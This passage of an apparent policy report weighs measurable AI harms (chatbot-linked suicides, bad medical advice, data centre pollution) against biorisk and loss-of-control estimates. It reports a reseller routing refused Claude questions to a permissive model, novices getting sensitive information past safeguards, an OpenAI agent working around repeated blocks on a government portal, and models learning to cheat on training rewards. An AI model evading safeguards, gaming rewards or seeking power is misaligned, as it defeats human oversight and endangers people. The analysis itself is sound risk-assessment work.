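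A chatbot with a high overall rate of direct answers isn't necessarily dangerous, because giving a crisis line to someone who asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts counts as a direct answer. The test also used single questions, while the worst cases reported in the press involved long relationships with chatbots.

For medical advice, the most thorough test of this kind is probably NOHARM, which Wu and colleagues described in *First, Do NOHARM* (2025). They took 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted a specialist. Experts rated more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers then asked 31 AI models what to do. In about 22% of cases, the worst model made recommendations that could severely harm the patient. Roughly three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as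 failing to suggest a needed test. The best models did better on safety than generalist physicians.

An agency cannot turn the 22% into a number of injured people. The calculation would look like this:

Injuries = people who ask × share who get harmful advice × share who follow it × share whom it hurts

NOHARM estimates only the second term, and only for questions that doctors wrote. Patients leave things out and misdescribe their symptoms, which probably makes the advice worse, but many will check with a doctor before they act. The models tested are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

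### The deaths that would happen anyway

Suicide is common enough that a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who die by suicide, whatever the product does. More than 720,000 people kill themselves each year, as Glasner and colleagues note, which is about 9 for every 100,000 people in the world. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on them at all, the yearly number of deaths would be:

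800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000

The real number may be higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and wealth, but it would still be in the tens of thousands.

Suppose just one in a hundred of those 72,000 people had told the chatbot what they were planning. There would be 720 such transcripts every year even if chatbots had caused no deaths. The press review found 36 cases. Such cases, even in much larger numbers, therefore cannot establish what share of deaths is attributable to chatbots.

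The transcripts are still useful. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, the product has a defect that the company should fix, whether or not the encouragement changed the outcome. A court can also decide that a company was negligent towards one person without knowing anything about the other 800 million users. But an agency can't estimate how many deaths it could prevent from transcripts alone, because they don't show what would have happened otherwise.

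Death statistics allow a rough comparison, but they are too coarse to detect a small change in the suicide rate. If chatbots raised the rate among those 800 million users by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year. That is more than most air disasters kill, but about 0.1% of the world's suicides. Estimates of the world total range from 720,000 to 800,000, a gap over a hundred times larger than the effect.

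National figures are more precise, but still not precise enough to reveal a small effect from chatbots. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, according to Cantor and colleagues. If half the population uses chatbots and this raises their risk by 1%, there would be about 245 more suicides a year. The American total rose by around 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An increase of 245 would be indistinguishable from the effects of recessions, gun sales, drug use and other factors.

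### Studies that could find an effect

How large would a study have to be? Imagine two groups of equal size, one that uses chatbots and one that does not, and assume that the groups are otherwise alike. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation gives the number of suicides that researchers would need to observe across both groups:

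Suicides needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln rate ratio)²

The rate ratio is the suicide rate among users divided by the rate among non-users. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

| True increase in risk | Rate ratio | Suicides needed | Person-years needed at 9 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 317,000 | 3.5 billion |
| 10% | 1.10 | 3,500 | 38 million |
| 50% | 1.50 | 190 | 2.1 million |
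| 100% | 2.00 | 65 | 730,000 |

Researchers would have to follow 800 million people for more than four years to detect a 1% increase. No one will run a study that large, and even a slight difference between the groups would outweigh so small an effect.

But harm from chatbots is unlikely to be spread evenly, so an effect too small to see in national statistics may be fairly easy to see among the people most affected. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe does not become 1% more likely to die by suicide. Suppose instead that all 720 additional deaths occur among 2 million people who have long, emotionally dependent conversations with chatbots, and that these people already had ten times the usual risk of suicide. About 1,800 of them would die by suicide in a year without chatbots and 2,520 with them, a 40% increase. Researchers could detect that increase from fewer than 300 suicides by following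 about 300,000 people at this level of risk for a year, half of them heavy users and half not.

Researchers could run a cohort study that links companies' usage records to hospital and death registers, with users' consent or strong legal protection for their privacy. Countries with good national registers, such as Denmark, are the obvious places to try this. A case-control study would instead compare the chatbot use of people who had attempted suicide with that of similar people who had not. This design is much cheaper for rare outcomes, but it requires reliable usage data for both groups.

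As in the adolescent research, distress may drive people to chatbots, and both designs have trouble accounting for this. A case-crossover study partly addresses the problem by comparing each person's chatbot use in the days before an attempt with their use some months earlier, which removes the influence of stable traits such as family history. It doesn't help if the person turned to the chatbot because they were getting worse.

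A randomized trial could measure how much harm a chatbot safeguard prevents. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous, but a company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and to the rest some months later. The researchers should count suicide attempts and emergency visits as well as deaths. Attempts outnumber deaths by perhaps 20 to 1, so the trial would need far fewer people than one that counted only deaths.

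Companies already change their products in ways that outsiders could study. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and model update of late 2025 cut undesirable responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If those responses had been causing many suicide attempts, attempts should have fallen afterwards among heavy users relative to everyone else. Checking this would require both usage data and health records, and hardly anyone has access to both.

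### Counting the people helped

Even a perfect study of deaths would measure only the net effect of chatbots. If chatbots drove 1,500 users to suicide in a year and talked 1,500 others out of it, the total number of suicides would stay at 72,000. An agency that looked only at the total would conclude that chatbots didn't matter, even though a safer design might have prevented the 1,500 deaths and still saved the other 1,500 users.

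Whether a chatbot helps depends on what the person would have had without it. *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* (Bory, 2025) reports that over a third of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers, and that one in four adults with mental illness reports an unmet need for treatment. A chatbot may well be a step down for somebody who would otherwise see a good therapist this week, but the alternative for somebody facing a six-month wait is a friend, a search engine or nothing. Studies that compare chatbots only with professional care will make them look worse than they are for people facing long waits.

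Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mental health chatbots reduced depression and anxiety over short periods, although the trials did not systematically record when a chatbot made someone worse. GAO reports that experts think better studies are needed and that it is too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care. Results from a supervised trial of a purpose-built product may not apply to a general chatbot that people use without supervision.

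The Sona study shows one way a chatbot might save lives. In the study's second phase, the system raised alerts about 172 people, and clinicians began trying to contact them an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert. Some of those people might never have told a doctor. But the clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 (42%), and because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show that the calls prevented any harm.

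Nobody can yet say whether chatbots increase or reduce suicides overall. But an agency usually has to decide whether to require a particular safeguard, rather than whether chatbots should exist. It can answer that question with a trial of the safeguard, even while the overall effect of chatbots is unknown. The trial should count people who stopped using the chatbot because of the safeguard and got no help elsewhere.

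### Deaths from data centre pollution

Air pollution from data centres presents the opposite measurement problem to chatbots. Doctors can't identify which patients died from the pollution, but researchers can estimate how many did, because decades of epidemiology have established how much a given amount of fine particles raises the death rate.

In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han and colleagues estimated that pollution from data centres in the United States could cause about 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030, mostly from the power plants that supply their electricity and partly from their own diesel generators. They calculated the emissions from forecasts of data centres' electricity use, then used an Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where the pollution would travel, how many people would breathe it and how many would die early.

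Each step of the estimate rests on an assumption. The forecast of electricity use may be the weakest, since it depends on how fast companies build data centres and how efficient their chips become. Emissions depend on whether the new electricity comes from coal, gas, nuclear or solar plants. The health model relies on the assumption that harm rises in proportion to pollution, even when the increase is small and spread across millions of people. Most epidemiologists accept this, but it is hard to verify at low levels of pollution. The estimate also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films, so AI's share is smaller than 1,300 and would have to be calculated separately.

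Still, the figure of 1,300 deaths is better supported than any figure for suicides linked to chatbots. It is also higher than the 720 deaths worldwide in the hypothetical 1% increase, though it has received far less publicity. Many of the 1,300 would be older people who were already ill, so the difference would be smaller, or disappear, if an agency counted years of life lost instead of deaths.

### What an agency should monitor

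Experts have started to ask for better data. On January 29, 2026, a research centre at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands held an online workshop with support from WHO. According to Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being*, the aim was to develop initial guidelines for using AI responsibly in this field. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), published on March 20, gives the recommendations:

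- Governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all such products, including those that nobody designed for mental health.
- Impact assessments and monitoring of AI products should include mental health.
- Developers should design mental health tools together with experts and people who have experienced mental illness, including young people.

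These recommendations come from a group of just over 30 experts and do not bind WHO. The first matters because rules written only for "mental health apps" would not cover ChatGPT, the product in most of the reported cases.

The second recommendation is to monitor effects on the determinants of health, which would include loneliness and sleep; short-term clinical measures, such as symptoms of depression; and long-term outcomes, such as emotional dependence. One participant called for independent funding to test these effects, which seems right because much of the current evidence comes from the companies. The published summary does not say who should collect the data or pay for it.

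An agency could start now by repeating tests like those of Cantor and colleagues every few months, on the apps local teenagers use as well as the famous ones. It could also pay for a survey that returns to the same people each year, which is the cheapest way to learn whether distress or heavy chatbot use comes first. The reports California will require from companies may add some information on exposure. In the United States, officials already combine death certificates with coroners' and police reports in the National Violent Death Reporting System, and they could add a standard question about chatbots.

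Emergency departments could ask patients about chatbot use when treating them for self-harm. They would need to ask the same of similar patients who came in for something else, such as a broken ankle. A hospital that asks only its self-harm patients will find a lot of chatbot use, because half of all adults use chatbots.

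## Estimating the chance and size of a catastrophe

An agency can begin to measure the harm chatbots do by counting the people harmed, but no AI-assisted pandemic is known to have happened, so researchers have to estimate its probability in other ways. They can ask experts for a number, split the event into steps and estimate each one, or run an experiment on a single step, such as whether a chatbot helps a beginner do laboratory work. All three approaches have produced results since 2025, and the results partly conflict.

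### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarizes what was then the largest survey on the subject. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

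The median expert said 0.3% a year. The institute then described 13 advances in AI and asked how each would change the answer. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving problems with experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic about every 330 years, on average, and about a 3% chance of at least one in a decade. At 1.5% a year, the average is one about every 67 years, and the chance in a decade is about 14%.

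Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The median expert would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. The experts gave that figure for a world in which AI had passed a test they considered very hard, and many probably assumed that such a world would also contain other dangerous advances. An early pass could mean that AI is progressing faster than they thought, which would support the higher figure, or that the test is a poorer measure of danger than they thought, which would not. To learn their current estimate, researchers would need to tell them what happened and ask again.

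The experts also thought that safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

The median's reliability depends on how the 46 experts were chosen. The institute recruited partly from workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose participants are presumably more worried than the average biologist. But 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, a combination that would be rare in a random sample of scientists.

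### Building an estimate from parts

A single number from an expert conceals the reasoning behind it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to make the reasoning visible for one type of event, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

1. the number of people with enough education and money to try
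2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered
3. the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, including the police
4. the share who would seriously try in a given year
5. the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
6. the number of deaths if it did

Multiplying the first five factors gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying all six gives expected deaths per year. Righetti made separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or technology, and everyone else.

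The evidence for these parameters is very uneven. Official statistics on degrees and wealth help estimate the first, and centuries of natural epidemics help estimate the last, but there is very little evidence on how many people would try. Righetti also needed to know how long a would-be attacker would keep going after early failures, since persistence affects success in the laboratory. He looked at past terrorist plots and then, as a check, at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He estimates that about 8% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for a year.

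If AI gives no further help, the model estimates a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year and 2,000 expected deaths. Righetti then assumed that AI raised the share of science and technology graduates who could make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, from about 1% to 11%, and helped them plan. With no new safeguards, the yearly chance rises to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If AI also helped people find viruses more dangerous than those already known, expected deaths would be about 52,000.

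In the 14,000 scenario, the number of people capable of making a virus rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try than people with biology doctorates. He also found that the effects of skill and willingness multiply, so if AI made an attack easier and publicity about this attracted more people to the idea, the combined effect would be much larger than that of either change alone.

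Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the same scenario was a 0.6% yearly chance and 8,000 expected deaths, with a range of 550 to 250,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which weakens the support their estimates give the model. They also disagreed a great deal, and on several parameters one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's. The uncertainty widened at each stage, with the reviewers' typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

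Righetti used the survey as one of the inputs to his model, so the model's 1% and the survey's 1.5% are not independent estimates. They also describe different events. The survey's figure covers any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while the model's excludes epidemics caused by governments and large groups but includes epidemics a tenth of that size.

### Why 1% of 2.5 million is not 14,000

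Righetti's central estimate for the deaths in an epidemic is 2.5 million. Anyone who multiplies this by the yearly chance gets a different answer from his:

0.0105 × 2,500,000 ≈ 26,000

This is probably because the 2.5 million is a mean and the 14,000 is a median. If an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median is 1 million, but the largest outcome raises the mean to 3.7 million. Righetti's range for deaths is similarly lopsided, running from 100,000 to 10 million with a mean of about 2.5 million and a median nearer 1 million.

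To combine the parameters, he had a computer draw a random value for each one from its plausible range, multiply the values, and repeat this 100,000 times. The 14,000 is the median result. Using the median death toll in place of the mean gives 0.0105 × 1,000,000 = 10,500, which is much closer to 14,000. The baseline figures differ in the same way. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750, while the model gives 2,000.

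This matters because expected deaths are an average, and a median ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. We can estimate the average roughly from the published range if we assume that the results follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value:

σ ≈ ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68

Mean ≈ 14,000 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 58,000

The same model can yield 14,000, 26,000 or 58,000 deaths a year, depending on what someone averages. The 58,000 figure is closest to the strict definition of expected deaths, but it is also the most fragile, because about half of it comes from the worst 5% of simulated results. In those results, several parameters are at the pessimistic end of their ranges together, and those values have the least evidence behind them. An agency that quotes any of these numbers should say what was averaged to get it.

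### Testing beginners

Much of the model depends on how far AI can replace training. Two experiments published in February 2026 tested this on novices, and their results at first seem contradictory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biology experience eight sets of difficult problems, all done at a computer. Some participants could use several AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

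That comparison may overstate how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice problems and 47 others doing the coding ones. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

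The AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices presumably asked poor questions or rejected good answers, so people with more practice might get better results from the same models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices worked alone on tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. A random half could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the rest had the internet without AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

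The difference of one person is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group had generally got further on partial progress. Using a model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate was also uncertain, and they chose the pooled analysis after the trial.

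As the weeks passed, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

The results are compatible if the main obstacle is carrying out the laboratory work rather than knowing how to do it. A chatbot can answer a written question, but a beginner in a laboratory also has to handle equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. The chatbots also made factual errors. On one task, they often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice had no easy way to tell.

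The laboratory trial is also close to the test that Righetti, one of its senior authors, had proposed for his 14,000 scenario. His threshold was a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate with AI, but in the trial the rate was slightly lower with AI. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 17%, just meeting the threshold. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell well short of it, but nine successes among 153 people are too few to be certain.

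The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after learning the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also said they would double their estimates of the risk if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They evidently think that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, as in Righetti's model.

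Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. The computer study mostly used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current ones. The laboratory result is still good evidence that a high test score need not translate into practical skill, but it is weak evidence of how much a novice could do with the best models of late 2026.

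### What companies have found

Companies can see who asks their models for help, but this may not show how many people would attempt an attack. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into requests users made in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities, saying it reports users when a threat seems credible.

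Righetti counts someone as trying only after at least a month of effort, so asking a chatbot a question does not by itself count as an attempt. His baseline implies roughly one successful release of a virus per century. Hundreds of people asking questions in one summer is compatible with that rate, because most of them may have been curious, writing a novel or testing the chatbot. The count of people asking also omits anyone who used another company's model or ran a free one on their own computer.

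Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, including research on making viruses spread more easily. Anthropic banned the accounts. In one case, the operator of a service that resold access to Claude returned within days, and when Claude would refuse a question, the service sent it to a more permissive model. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models, which the company judged to have provided only limited help.

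Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Research that makes a virus more dangerous can also help people design a vaccine or recognize a natural threat early, and the company admits that it often cannot tell which purpose the research serves. The cases show that working scientists want AI's help with risky research and will evade restrictions to get it, but they provide little information about terrorists. If anything, they point to the danger of an accident or a weapons program at a well-equipped institute, which Righetti's model leaves out.

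Epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina reviewed the subject that month in an essay published on Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She takes the five cases as evidence that some people are already trying to use AI to do harm, which goes further than Anthropic does. Her overall assessment is more measured. AI makes knowledge easier to get, but somebody still has to grow and handle dangerous pathogens, and she expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. She considers it an open question how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in skill, equipment and time. The laboratory trial supports her on this point.

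Jetelina also argues that a biological trade-off keeps most viruses from being both very deadly and very contagious. This is somewhat reassuring about extinction but less so about catastrophes, because a virus can kill a great many people without being especially deadly. COVID-19 killed only a small percentage of those it infected, but it caused about 20 million excess deaths in three years, by the figure Righetti uses. Smallpox was an exception to the trade-off. It spread readily and killed roughly 30% of the people who caught it.

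### Loss of control

These methods work much less well for loss of control over AI systems. Natural pandemics show how many people a new virus can kill, but there is no similar record of AI systems that people could not stop, and nobody can run a trial of the whole event.

Researchers can still break the argument into parts. The best-known attempt is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the probability of each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming that the earlier claims were true.

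| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems with the right goals are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look good enough to use | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power over people, with serious effects | 65% |
| This continues until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
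| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's total was about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%. The inputs are one person's judgements, and small differences in them build up when they are multiplied. Someone who gave every claim 80% would get a total of 26%, compared with less than 2% for someone who gave every claim 50%.

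The warnings became much more urgent in the autumn of 2026. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September over fears that AI companies were not acting responsibly (Ortutay, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). Jetelina mentions a researcher who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 at more than 10%. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the use of human feedback to train AI, spoke in Toronto of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat.

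Forecasts of AI's abilities also changed. The AI Futures Project said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress a lot. The update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

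Powerful AI could arrive soon without people losing control of it. In Carlsmith's calculation, early arrival mainly affects the first claim, and raising that claim's probability from 65% to 100% increases the estimated chance of catastrophe from about 5% to 8%. Early arrival could add more risk indirectly by leaving less time to learn how to give AI systems the right goals. But most of the disagreement between someone who estimates a 1% chance and someone who estimates 50% must come from the claims about what goals such systems would have and whether anyone could stop them.

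The sceptical case is strongest on those claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with almost any goal will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

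Thorstad thinks the usual evidence does not show this. In the standard examples, a simple program learns the wrong lesson from training, such as collecting keys when it should be opening chests. He argues that language models trained on most of human knowledge understand instructions and morality far better than such programs do. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also examines mathematical theorems that supposedly prove that AI systems will seek power, and concludes that they don't show it either.

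The bank robbery example is persuasive against the claim that power-seeking is inevitable. The GPT-4o example is less persuasive, because a model's answer to an ethics question is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal had an innocent assignment, but it still worked around repeated blocks. That is very far from disempowering humanity, but people would not have predicted this kind of behavior from a polite conversation with the agent.

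Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish a catastrophe, which leaves open how likely one is. A health agency that accepts his whole argument might reasonably put the chance well below Carlsmith's 5%, but he gives no reason to put it at zero.

Even leading AI scientists remain divided over how likely a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have all expressed serious concern, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance.

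In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's experts and superforecasters both considered biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. A health agency that concentrates on engineered pandemics is therefore choosing the risk it can do most about, which may not be the one these forecasters considered most likely.

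The definition of a catastrophe makes these figures hard to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the question was about an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. Forecasts of that kind would not count an AI failure that killed 200,000 people, which any agency would consider a disaster.

### How forecasters have done so far

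It will be a long time before anyone can check the forecasts of catastrophe. A decade without a human-caused epidemic is by far the most likely outcome whether the yearly chance is 0.3% or 1.5%, so such a decade would hardly help us choose between the two estimates.

We can check what the same sorts of people predicted about AI's abilities, and they have mostly underestimated them, including on the virology test and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but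 still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The laboratory trial is an exception. Superforecasters predicted its result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. Most forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards, so they had probably expected AI to help novices more than it did. One trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate how much that will change in the physical world. It would therefore be a mistake to raise every risk estimate just because forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

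The forecasting record justifies taking early dates more seriously. Forecasters who expected powerful AI in the 2040s or later have repeatedly had to revise their estimates, nearly always toward earlier dates. Some serious forecasters now expect that systems that could plausibly escape human control will exist within two years, before a typical health department's five-year plan ends. They may be wrong, and even if such systems do arrive that soon, Thorstad may be right about how they will behave.

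Loss of control is therefore now better described as disputed than as distant, because the disagreement is more about whether it will happen than about whether the technology is decades away. An agency that left it out of its plans in 2022 because there was plenty of time would need a different reason today, such as a considered view that the risk is very small, or confidence that another part of government is dealing with it.

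## Comparing a measured harm with an uncertain catastrophe

Two common tools that health departments use to rank very different problems are the Hanlon method, a scoring formula, and a grid that plots how likely an event is against how bad it would be. Neither can reliably rank suicides linked to chatbots against an engineered pandemic.

The examples below use an invented American state of 6 million people. Assume for now that chatbots cause 9 suicides a year there.

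### Scoring with the Hanlon method

NACCHO's *Guide to Prioritization Techniques*, written for local health departments in the United States, describes the method that J.J. Hanlon developed. Staff rate each problem from 0 to 10 on three criteria and combine the ratings:

D = [A + (2 × B)] × C

The priority score is the size of the problem plus twice its seriousness, multiplied by the effectiveness of the available interventions. McLean County, Illinois, gave heart disease 10 for size, 10 for seriousness and 7 for effectiveness, so its score was (10 + 20) × 7 = 210. Cancer scored 168 and came third.

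The trouble starts with size. On NACCHO's sample scale, a problem that affects more than 25% of the population gets a 9 or 10, and one that affects less than 0.01% gets 0. In our state, 0.01% is 600 people. Nine suicides therefore score 0, and so does a pandemic that has not happened. Suppose staff rate seriousness at 9 for the suicides and 10 for the pandemic, and think that they could prevent 20% to 40% of the harm in either case, which is worth 4 for effectiveness:

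Chatbot suicides: [0 + (2 × 9)] × 4 = 72

Engineered pandemic: [0 + (2 × 10)] × 4 = 80

The pandemic scores slightly higher overall, but it gets no points for size. Using expected deaths in place of actual cases would barely change that. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year would have to kill 60,000 people, or 1% of the state's population, to score one point for size.

McLean County avoided this problem by emphasizing the people at risk, but this requires somebody to decide who is at risk. If half the state uses chatbots and 0.15% of those users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 4,500 people are in immediate danger. That is 0.075% of the population, which scores 2.

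| Who counts towards size | Chatbot suicides | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| People who died last year | Size 0, score 72 | Size 0, score 80 |
| People in immediate danger | Size 2, score 80 | Size 0, score 80 |
| Everyone exposed | Size 10, score 112 | Size 10, score 120 |

The scores are so close that one more point for effectiveness would put either problem first, and nobody has measured how many deaths a chatbot safeguard prevents. Effectiveness multiplies the rest of the score, so a problem that an agency can reduce by less than 5% scores 0 even if it could kill everyone. Loss of control over AI would score 0 for a typical health department. The department could reasonably use that score to decide where to send its staff, but it is a very poor measure of how worried the department should be.

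After scoring, departments use a test called PEARL to check whether a program would be proper, economically sensible, acceptable to the community, affordable and legal. If the program fails any of these criteria, the department drops the problem from the list unless it can fix the obstacle. Maryland's proposed chatbot office would have had trouble with both money and legal authority.

NACCHO calls its scales arbitrary and tells departments to set their own, so a department could design one that gives weight to rare catastrophes, but that choice would also decide the result. The National Academies' *Sample Prioritization Process*, which rates size, seriousness and "changeability", states that its formula does not give the right answer and mainly helps a group reach a shared understanding. The Hanlon method is probably useful in the same way, because it makes staff say what they think "size"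 means, which they might otherwise never discuss.

### Plotting risks on a grid

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) ranks national emergencies by likelihood and impact. The bands below combine its likelihood scale with its scale for deaths. Deaths are only one part of the impact score, which also covers things like economic damage and disruption to essential services.

| Score | Chance of happening | Deaths |
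|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They estimate the chance of that scenario occurring within two years for malicious risks and within five years for all others.

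Righetti's model of bioterrorism has an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. If those deaths fall in proportion to population, about 1,800 would be in our state, which scores 5 for impact. His baseline chance of 0.15% a year is about 0.3% over two years, which scores 2 for likelihood. If AI helps attackers as much as he assumed, the two-year chance is about 2.1% and scores 3. The sevenfold increase in risk therefore raises the likelihood score by one point.

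Suicides linked to chatbots would not appear on the grid. The register covers "acute" risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response, and it classes AI as a "chronic" risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* traces this distinction to a recommendation by the Royal Academy of Engineering. The distinction makes sense for suicides that happen one at a time throughout the year, but it also keeps loss of control off the grid, even though that could happen as suddenly as any risk on it.

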